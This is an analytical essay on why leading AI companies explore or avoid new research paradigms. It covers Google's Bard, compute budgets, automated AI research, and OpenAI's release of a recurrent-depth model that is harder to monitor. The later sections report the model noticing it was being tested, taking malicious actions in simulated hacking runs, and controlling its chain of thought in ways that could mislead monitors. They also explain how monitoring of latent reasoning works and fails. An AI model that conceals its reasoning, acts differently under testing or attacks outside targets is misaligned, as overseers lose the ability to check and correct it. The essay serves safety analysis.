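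This caution lasted about two months. By the end of January 2023, Google had asked one of its AI teams in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first demonstration, and the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion in a day. Mollman (2023) reports that at a meeting in March, employees questioned Pichai about the "demoralizing" demonstration, and executives told them that Bard was not meant to be a search engine.

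### Why did Google wait?

Google may have feared for its search revenue, because a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at search results and the advertisements beside them. Waiting could protect that revenue only until a rival's chatbot became popular, as ChatGPT did when it gained millions of users. The dates therefore fit Reinganum's account, in which an incumbent hurries when a rival looks likely to succeed.

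But there is little direct evidence for this motive. Pichai and Dean did not mention search revenue, though they would have had good reason not to. Google was also already using an earlier language model, BERT, to help answer searches, so it wasn't avoiding the technology altogether. Two months after ChatGPT's release, an Economist Intelligence Unit analyst told the Associated Press that the chatbot was too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to seriously threaten Google's search business, though Google may have disagreed.

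The second possible reason, harm to the brand, has better support. Google had warned about misuse and misleading output when it announced LaMDA, and Ghahramani spoke about responsibility before anyone outside OpenAI knew how popular ChatGPT would be. So Google was concerned before it had any lateness to excuse, although the phrase "reputational risk" dates from December. The reaction to Bard's error suggests that the risk was real, though investors may also have been worrying about search.

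ChatGPT had shown that the public would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes, which Google learned without taking the risk itself, and it had given Google more to lose by waiting. Fear for the brand doesn't explain the reversal by itself, because a mistake could still embarrass Google in February. In the earlier example with a risk of accidents, the incumbent had nothing to gain from a drastic innovation until a rival appeared. An incumbent can be sincerely worried about accidents and still release the product once it has a competitor.

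The last explanation is that LaMDA was not good enough. Sloan's experience supports this, but he thought ChatGPT was not a very good literary assistant either. Google could hardly have turned an inadequate product into a good one in the ten weeks between ChatGPT's release and Bard's announcement, and the demonstration suggests that it hadn't. Poor quality may explain why Google released nothing in 2021, but the main change by the end of 2022 was that Google would accept more imperfection.

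The timing doesn't show whether Google was acting on fear for its search business or for its brand, since ChatGPT's success affected both at once. It does show that Google delayed releasing a chatbot much more than it delayed the research. The delay is also hard to attribute entirely to concern for the public because, as O'Brien notes, Google had forced out prominent researchers who were examining the technology's risks.

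### How much of the computing goes to experiments?

Since ChatGPT's release, the leading AI companies have told outsiders less about their methods, but their spending on computing gives a rough idea of how much research they do. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6% of this went to the final training runs that produced its released models. The rest went to experiments and other preparatory work.

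Epoch AI based the total on figures that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The figures included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter being one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024. It then estimated the cost of each final run, assuming for GPT-4.5 that between 40,000 and 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. The result is therefore very rough, but the final runs would have to have cost about five times the estimate to make up half of the total.

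The 90% figure covers all of OpenAI's research computing outside final training runs, whether or not it was exploratory. Before training a large language model, a company may train dozens of small ones to compare different mixtures of text. These runs count as experiments, but they improve the current paradigm. The figure also includes failed runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Final runs can include exploratory work too. The cost of o1's final run counts as final training even though o1 was the first model of its kind that OpenAI sold. A company could therefore do much more or less exploration without changing this percentage.

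The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. MiniMax's share would be close to Z.ai's without its video models, one of which accounted for about 40% of its training cost. A company that copies others should need fewer experiments, which seems to fit MiniMax's higher share, but Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

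Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides computing between these uses, so outsiders cannot tell how much, if any, goes to other paradigms.

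Anthropic's accounts do show that exploration can cost a firm sales, which the replacement effect leaves out. The company told investors that its customers wanted more computing than it could supply. Its revenue was $16.3 billion and it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar spent brought in about $6.80. If it moved a dollar's worth of chips from customers to an exploratory project, it might lose several dollars of sales, even if the project failed and never threatened Claude. A laboratory with no customers would lose only the rent on the chips. The average probably overstates what one more chip would earn, and Anthropic must already give up some sales to do as much research as it does. But every project that uses these chips has this cost, so researchers with unusual ideas have to compete for them with paying customers as well as with the team building the next model.

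A tiny share of a large AI company's computing budget could pay for serious exploration. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. One per cent of that would be $500 million, about as much as OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024.

### A dispute over research at OpenAI

In February 2026, ten current and former employees told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, The Irish Times' reprint of the story, reports that OpenAI researchers have to ask senior executives for computing power. Several people said that researchers who did not work on language models often got none, or too little to tell whether their ideas worked. The teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators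 felt neglected, and one person said that the company had wound down other projects unrelated to language models.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that "long-term, foundational research" still accounted for most of the company's computing and investment, and that OpenAI had hundreds of projects that researchers had started on their own initiative, on questions beyond any single product.

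Chen and the employees could both be right. Foundational research on how language models learn would count towards the majority Chen cited, but it would not help a colleague who wanted to replace language models. Chen also said OpenAI's long-term plan is to build an automated researcher, which the company hopes to do mainly by improving its existing models. He did not say how much computing goes to work that doesn't involve language models, which OpenAI would have to disclose to settle the dispute.

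The clearest individual case is Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models and left in January after seven years. He wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model learn from new data without losing what it had learned before. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power. People familiar with the dispute said that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design was more promising.

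According to that account, Pachocki refused because of technical risk. Nobody quoted in the story said OpenAI feared losing ChatGPT's revenue to a model that kept learning, or considered such a model too dangerous. Turning down weak proposals is part of a chief scientist's job, and it is too early to know whether this one was weak. But a company that has succeeded with one approach tends to promote people who believe in it, so Pachocki's judgement could be honest and still reflect the habits Henderson found in makers of chip-printing machines.

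Competition was also a reason. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models in independent tests. One former employee said that companies racing to have the best model every quarter have to stick to what they know best. This differs from the simplest theory of leaders and laggards, in which the firm that is behind prefers a risky bet. OpenAI was only slightly behind and could hope to catch up within months by ordinary means, while a new paradigm might have taken years.

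The other two departures in the story are weaker evidence about exploration, because neither person left over a technical approach that OpenAI had declined to fund. Andrea Vallone worked on policy for how models should behave, and Tom Cunningham reportedly thought that OpenAI's economic research was becoming promotional.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta also began to favour product work over its long-term AI laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, founded FAIR in 2013 and gave its researchers unusual freedom to choose projects and publish their results. In 2025, after a disappointing reception for its Llama 4 language models, Meta reorganised its AI work under a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. That October it cut about 600 jobs across its AI teams, including FAIR, but spared the new group building its main models. LeCun,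 who had long argued that language models could not lead to human-level intelligence, said in November that he was leaving to start a company.

Meta spent heavily on catching up with the same kind of model its rivals sold, although the theory of leaders and laggards predicts that a firm so clearly behind would take more technical risk. Perhaps Meta thought that money would close the gap, or that it could not wait for LeCun's approach. Its earlier support for FAIR is evidence that an incumbent can fund exploration for more than a decade. But Meta's revenue came from advertising throughout that time, so FAIR's work did not threaten an AI product that Meta depended on.

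Google DeepMind has publicly shown a broader range of research. In August 2025 it announced Genie 3, a world model that generates environments a user can move around in. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said later that year that about half of the laboratory's effort went into scaling up and half into innovation. This is his own rough estimate, and "innovation" could include better ways to train Gemini. Still, Genie 3 shows that at least one incumbent was working on an approach that new companies now describe as their alternative to language models.

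### Has corporate AI research narrowed?

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. Corporate safety research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. Only 4% of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use, compared with 6% of the academic ones.

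This is evidence that safety research has narrowed, but not that companies have moved away from other paradigms. Strauss and colleagues found papers by searching for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", so a company that stopped all its work on robots or world models might look much the same in their data. They also could not count unpublished research.

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked more directly at technical methods. They found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing and that research involving companies was less diverse than purely academic work. Companies specialised in methods that needed a lot of data and computing power. The study predates ChatGPT, so the later pressure to sell chatbots cannot have caused this pattern. Even before they had a product to protect, companies had a sound reason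 to choose those methods, because they had the most data and computing power.

### Success and rising cost

In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that progress in the current paradigm gives firms less reason to invest in alternatives. Reports about OpenAI are consistent with this. A person familiar with its research told the *Financial Times* that the company was getting "really big gains" from treating language models as an engineering problem. Projects that might take five years to produce results then have to compete with work that will probably produce them within months.

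If each further gain costs more than the last, alternatives should become more attractive. Suppose an incumbent has enough chips for only one of two projects. It could spend 10 to improve its language model and earn another 30, a net gain of 20. Or it could spend 10 on a new product with a one-in-ten chance of success. If a rival has an even chance of making that product, success is worth 110 to the incumbent, as in the earlier example, so the expected net gain is only 1. The incumbent will improve its language model, but if the same improvement came to cost more than 29, the new product would be the better choice.

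The incumbent in this example keeps improving the old product until doing so brings almost no profit. A real company might change sooner, because it could see the cost rising and would want a replacement ready. It might also find a cheaper way to improve its existing product. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI got more from the later stages of training. OpenAI responded to the high cost of larger models by looking for a better method similar to its existing one, and it did not have to give up language models.

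Epoch AI put OpenAI's research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. The increase suggests that OpenAI still expected enough from the current paradigm to justify the cost. As spending rises, a small exploratory team also takes up a smaller share of the budget, so exploration could become easier to afford even before progress slows.

### The new laboratories

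Several prominent researchers have left large AI companies to work on other approaches. The funding figures below come from company announcements and press reports up to spring 2026.

| Laboratory | Approach | Founder and former employer | Money raised | Investors that profit from current AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that learn largely from video and other sensory data | Yann LeCun, Meta | About $1 billion | Nvidia |
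| Ineffable Intelligence | Systems that learn from their own trial and error more than from human text | David Silver, Google DeepMind | About $1.1 billion | Google, Nvidia |
| Safe Superintelligence | Mostly undisclosed; it plans no product before a safe superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | About $3 billion | Alphabet, Nvidia |

LeCun makes the usual argument for world models, which is that text teaches a system too little about the physical world. He worked on such systems for years at FAIR, so Meta funded the early research. When he left, he said Meta would partner with his new company.

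Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only from games against itself. Silver hopes to extend this approach to problems where no human knows the answer. The technical risk is high because most useful work lacks the clear rules and winner of a game. The approach may also be quite hazardous, since a system that learns without human examples could find methods that people don't expect or understand.

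Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and helped start its work on large language models. His company promises to avoid commercial distractions until it has built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Few companies with quarterly revenue could make that promise, because it depends on having no product to defend. Outsiders know too little about the company's methods to tell whether it has a new paradigm.

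Each of these founders could raise at least $1 billion before selling anything, so a lack of investors did not force them to stay with their former employers. But these sums are small for the largest incumbents. OpenAI plans to spend nearly $1 billion a week on computing in 2026, so it could match AMI Labs' funding with about a week's computing budget, though it would not necessarily have researchers as good as LeCun's.

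This table includes only people who left, so it doesn't establish that incumbents leave new paradigms to entrants. A researcher who gets enough support for an unusual idea has less reason to start a company, and outsiders may never hear about the project. Suppose ten researchers at a large company propose new paradigms, and the company funds seven. If the other three leave and raise money, the press will report three ideas that the company rejected, and an observer who counted only new laboratories would think that it had rejected every new paradigm its researchers proposed.

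A second bias is that investors are more likely to give $1 billion to a famous scientist than to an unknown one with the same idea, so the table may reflect reputations more than promising research. Many founders also tell investors that the large companies have overlooked something, and they benefit from saying so, although LeCun believed it long before he had a company to promote.

A researcher's departure also does not prove that the former employer would not pursue the idea. Silver could have left because he wanted more control, a larger share of the profits or freedom from Gemini's deadlines. Testing whether established firms neglect new paradigms would require a list of the proposals they received and what they did with them. No company has published one.

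### Are incumbents buying insurance?

Google's investment in Ineffable Intelligence looks like a hedge. Google loses a small amount of money if Silver's approach fails, but owns part of the company that may take its customers if it succeeds. An incumbent can also hedge by copying a rival's project in its own laboratory, but then it has to find the right researchers, which it doesn't need to do if it buys a stake in the rival.

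But a small stake covers little of the loss unless the new paradigm is worth far more than the old one. In the earlier example, an entrant that succeeds with a drastic innovation earns 160 and costs the incumbent its old profit of 100. An incumbent that owned 10% of the entrant would get back only 16. To recover the full 100, it would need to own 62.5%, which would make the entrant close to a subsidiary. If the entrant would instead earn 1,600, a 10% stake would return 160, which is more than the loss.

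Owning part of a rival also slightly weakens the incumbent's reason to do the research itself, because it loses less if that rival succeeds. If the entrant has an even chance of success, an incumbent with a 10% stake would gain 102 from its own success, instead of 110 without the stake. This effect is probably too small to change many decisions, but it works in the same direction as the free-riding in the models of experimentation.

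Large companies also make such investments for reasons unrelated to new paradigms. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to partners including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Google's shares in Anthropic protect it if Claude beats Gemini, but not if something else replaces language models. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every AI company and gains a customer whichever approach a new laboratory takes.

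An investor in a start-up may also learn early whether its research is working, and may have a better chance of buying the company later. An investor could want either benefit without thinking that the current paradigm is in danger. Google's investments show that it is willing to spend a little on approaches outside its own laboratory, but not whether it would otherwise have explored them itself.

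### Automating AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic are openly working to automate AI research, which both describe as dangerous. This is the main counterexample to the idea that established firms avoid dangerous research. The ultimate goal is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without people directing each step.

The companies' own figures suggest the work is advancing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, the typical researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at OpenAI's list prices, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth.

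By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. Anthropic later put the figure for September at more than 90%.

The companies report all of these numbers themselves, and each gains from looking advanced to investors and customers. The numbers may also reflect changes in habit as well as ability. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from researchers handing over different tasks. A company's share of AI-written code can rise because the AI writes more code than people would have, not only because it replaces them. The spending figures measure use, not whether the research got better.

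OpenAI's more detailed results are less dramatic. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for customers. Researchers who worked on the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

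Both companies have warned about the risks of this research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that people lose control of AI systems. In its IPO filing, it also warned prospective investors that a model could pass flaws on to its successors in ways that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list as many risks as they can in such filings, partly to avoid lawsuits, but few include risks to humanity.

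OpenAI's Pachocki has called AI an "alien mind". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that Pachocki warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown even as his company announced its progress. OpenAI says its reports should not be read as an intention to pursue full self-improvement. It also says the time its researchers spend on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. But the company has stated that it aims to build an automated researcher, which may differ from full self-improvement mainly in how much people continue to supervise it.

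The economic theory explains this fairly well. Automated research improves the product that an incumbent already sells, so it takes little profit away from existing business. Its technical risk is low because coding agents already do useful work, and customers pay for the same agents. The company would also suffer only part of the harm from the worst accident. Continual learning lacked most of these advantages for OpenAI when Tworek proposed it. Incumbents therefore seem to avoid uncertain research more than they avoid dangerous research.

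Rivalry gives Anthropic another reason to continue. Fortune (2026) reports that in June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in more than one country stopped on the same terms. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that automating its own research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This is his interpretation, and he is critical of how Anthropic describes the danger. If he is right, Anthropic is taking the risk for a reason similar to Google's when it released Bard.

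Automated research could eventually change how much incumbents explore. If agents could test a hundred unusual ideas cheaply, a large company would no longer have to take scarce researchers away from its main product, and the companies with the most computing power could explore the most. OpenAI's agents cannot do this yet. Some of its researchers complained that the agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that people have to check before scaling it up. A new paradigm would also need a lot of unfamiliar software, and the agents did worst at writing code for running models. But one researcher told OpenAI that he had no confidence that people would stay better than agents at generating ideas for much longer.

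## Why did OpenAI release a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported the same day that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to press reports, OpenAI had built the model with recurrent depth, a design that lets it reason more before it writes anything. This looks like another case of an incumbent accepting a hazard to improve a product it already sells. But the public record leaves some doubt about how much of the drop in monitorability came from the design, and more doubt about why OpenAI accepted the drop.

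### How recurrent depth works

Astral Codex Ten, a blog connected with the forecast *AI 2027*, which had warned about AI that reasons in ways people can't read, explains the design with a tiny language model that has four layers. An ordinary model of this size passes its numbers through the four layers in order and then produces a word. In the looped version, the numbers go through the middle two layers three times:

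1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The model now does eight steps of processing before it produces a word, although it still has only four layers. A model with L layers that runs m of them k times has a depth of L + m(k − 1), which here is 4 + 2(3 − 1) = 8. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer.

Looping gives a small model some of the ability of a larger one, because it gets eight steps of processing from only four stored layers. A repeated layer is less useful than a new one, though, since it applies the same knowledge again.

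Each word from the looped model takes about twice as much computation as a word from the ordinary model, so looping saves money only if it allows a smaller model or shorter reasoning. Suppose the ordinary model takes four steps per word and needs 1,500 words of reasoning to solve a problem, for a total of 6,000 steps. A looped model that takes eight steps per word but needs only 600 words would take 4,800 steps. If it needed more than 750 words, it would take more computation than the ordinary model.

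The shorter reasoning also worries safety researchers. Suppose a problem takes 24 steps that a model must do in order. The ordinary model has to write at least five intermediate results, and the looped model only two. For an eight-step problem, the ordinary model has to write one and the looped model none. Real models don't divide their work this neatly, but a deeper model can generally do more before it has to write.

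These ideas were public well before Astra. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites several papers that showed such reasoning was feasible, including *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) and the paper on recurrent depth, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025). In Hao and colleagues' approach, the model feeds its final internal numbers back in as the next input, in place of a word, so it can take many steps of reasoning without writing any of them. A looped model, by contrast, still produces a word each time it finishes its loops.

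The technical risk was probably moderate. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models on school mathematics problems. A model that answered immediately got about 26% right, two that reasoned in internal numbers got about 56%, and one that wrote out its steps got 62%. On questions about everyday knowledge, the model that answered immediately did best, followed by the two that reasoned in internal numbers and then the one that wrote out its steps. These models had only about a billion parameters, so a large company would still have had to test whether the benefits held at its own scale.

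### The advice OpenAI had helped to write

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that monitoring models' reasoning misses some misbehaviour but is promising enough to deserve investment. They warned that the ability to monitor reasoning might not last, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, 2026).

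The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, went further in January 2026 with its advice to prefer designs that need written reasoning.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry." But neither document was a promise, and a developer could have complied with both and still decided that lower costs mattered more. Adler's description fits what many researchers believed the industry had agreed to better than it fits the documents' wording.

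### What OpenAI has confirmed

On 1 September 2026, two days before the release, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth. OpenAI wrote the same day that it would deploy the model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says *The Information*'s report relied on an unnamed source with knowledge of Astra's development. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning.)

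Pachocki replied on social media that OpenAI cared deeply about such monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4." He didn't deny that the model used recurrence. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That comes close to confirming the design, but Davies and Bearman, whose November report covers events through October, still write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

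| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An unnamed source, and replies from OpenAI researchers that imply it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, without the figures behind it |
| Its chain of thought is much less monitorable than earlier models' | OpenAI's own tests |
| Recurrent depth caused the loss | No direct evidence; OpenAI denies that architecture explains one part of it |

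The strongest evidence of a loss comes from OpenAI's own safety report, released with the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI's researchers had Astra perform various tasks and then asked a second model what Astra had done, for example whether a hint had influenced its answer. The second model did worse when it read Astra's reasoning than when it read GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. When Astra wrote more, much of the gap disappeared, except in two of the tests.

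The second model also generally did worse when given everything, including Astra's actions. It did better than before when given only the actions, though OpenAI attributed some of that improvement to quirks in the tests.

OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without any written reasoning than earlier models could. Results from the UK's AISI suggested that the tasks it could manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version with written reasoning switched off, but the result still matters because a model that doesn't need to write down a plan gives overseers less to read.

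Astra had also become much better at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, it complied 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI considers this a warning sign because a model with that much control over its written reasoning might be able to make it misleading. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that the model can do without much reasoning.

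### Did recurrent depth cause the loss?

OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement doesn't cover Astra's shorter chains of thought or the tasks it could do without writing out its reasoning, which are the effects one would expect from looping.

Two months later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote and which supports both sides of this question. The paper reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but so does better prediction of text in the first stage of training, which developers seek in every new model. Later training by trial and error, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers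 expect models' chains of thought to become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

Evidence from other companies also suggests that architecture is only part of the cause. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models and reported a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its chain of thought. Neither company is publicly known to have released a looped model, but leading developers disclose little about their architectures, so these models could be looped too.

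If most of the loss in monitorability came from ordinary progress, OpenAI could not have avoided it just by building Astra without loops. It would have had to change other parts of the training or hold back a more capable model, and either would have been a much bigger sacrifice.

### Is a loop any worse than an extra layer?

Astral Codex Ten sets out the main argument in OpenAI's defence. A four-layer model that loops through its layers to do eight steps can reason silently for about as long as an ordinary eight-layer model. Developers have added layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, without much complaint from safety researchers. If Astra does the equivalent of, say, 180 layers of processing, it makes little difference to an overseer whether OpenAI used loops or added layers.

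This is a good reply to anyone who objects to loops themselves, but it doesn't show that greater depth is harmless. It could equally mean that critics should have been watching the number of layers all along. Outsiders also can't check the comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI never published that model's depth.

Loops may also be easier to increase. A developer can add depth by running the same layers more often, while getting ten times the depth from ordinary layers requires building and storing a far larger model. Many of the critics worried more about future increases in looping than about Astra. Kahn reports that several experts did not think the design necessarily made Astra's own reasoning much harder to monitor, but feared that other companies would copy it and take it further. According to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* (2026), a Turkish summary of a TechCrunch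 article, Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the looping and make the chain of thought useless for monitoring.

Looping has practical limits for now. Each extra loop adds computation to every word, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between better words and more words. Astral Codex Ten adds that models learn to reason in words partly from people's written reasoning, and that developers can't currently train a large model to loop until it has solved a whole problem. The small latent models that Ferreira and colleagues tested had learned by imitating written reasoning, so this obstacle may not last.

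### Can overseers read the internal numbers instead?

If researchers could read a model's internal numbers reliably, a shorter chain of thought would matter less. In August 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested this by giving models questions with the correct answer included as a hint, and training monitors to detect when the hint had changed a model's answer. The most consistently successful monitor was a small program that examined the internal numbers as the model gave its answer. It worked about as well on latent reasoning as on written reasoning. They concluded that latent reasoning is not necessarily harder to monitor, and that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more.

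The result is encouraging but doesn't settle much about Astra. Detecting the use of a hint is far easier than understanding a plan, and the models tested reasoned through latent chains, not looped layers. The researchers also trained their monitors on labelled examples of the behaviour they wanted to catch, which a developer wouldn't have for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet. The monitors held up well on new mathematics problems but became less accurate on a new set of everyday questions.

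Google DeepMind has studied DiffusionGemma, a larger model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, passing partly unreadable numbers from each revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured its opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest sequence of computation a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. This depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model, if nobody can read the numbers passed between revisions, but only 1.1 times if people can read them.

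They then replaced the numbers with a few likely words at each position, and the model performed just as well. Under one version of the test, most of these words were guesses at the final text. In separate tests, DiffusionGemma was about as monitorable as Gemma 4. So a design that looks very opaque can turn out to be fairly transparent. But Engels and colleagues warn that DiffusionGemma's transparency depended on particular choices in how Google built and trained it, which keep its internal numbers close to those for real words. Outsiders have no comparable analysis of Astra, and only someone with access to its internals could do one.

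### Three explanations for OpenAI's decision

OpenAI made at least two decisions, and they may have had different causes. It chose Astra's design before it could know how monitorable the finished model would be. By the time it released the model, it had measured the loss of monitorability and called it substantial.

Critics' most forceful explanation is competition. *Caution* (2026), an opinion column published in Mint the week after the release, argues that Sam Altman decided the commercial advantage was worth pursuing and so started a more dangerous race. OpenAI had been under pressure, as Altman's "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 showed. According to TechCrunch, *The Information* also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the same technique. If OpenAI knew or guessed this, it might have expected to gain little by holding back.

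But OpenAI also delayed some work on Astra for safety reasons. Before the release, it paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until they met stricter security requirements. A company that cared only about being first would have been reluctant to do that, although it might still have done so to avoid another security incident.

Lower running costs would have appealed to OpenAI even if it had no rivals. Kahn notes that many business customers were complaining about the price of the most advanced models, and Hashim describes the design as a way to get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI has not published how much it saved. It added monitoring to every external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it called "significant compute cost", so it spent some of the saving on making up for weaker oversight.

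It is hard to tell whether a company adopted deep loops to save money or to keep up with competitors, because a cheaper model also helps it win customers. The two motives would lead to different behaviour if every leading developer credibly agreed to avoid deep loops, but OpenAI has not faced that situation. A company that had adopted them only to keep up would then be glad to stop, while one that wanted to save money would still be tempted to use them.

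A third possibility is that OpenAI's leaders thought the loss would be small. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 and the reported limits on looping both fit this. He also said he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Someone who believed that might see little point in giving up an efficient design to protect monitoring that would weaken anyway. These beliefs could explain why OpenAI chose the design, but they can't explain why it released the model, because by then it had its own test results.

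OpenAI justified the release by arguing that a better-behaved model can be safer overall even if it is harder to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the system card, argued that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to behave as its developers intended. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour.

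That argument is reasonable if the behavioural tests are reliable, but outside testers were less sure that they are. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Researchers rely partly on the chain of thought to tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it detects a test. As written reasoning becomes less informative, the tests that OpenAI used to justify the release will be harder to interpret.

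None of this public evidence establishes why OpenAI released the model. All three explanations could be true at once, and only OpenAI's internal discussions would show how much each mattered.

### Why the design suited an incumbent

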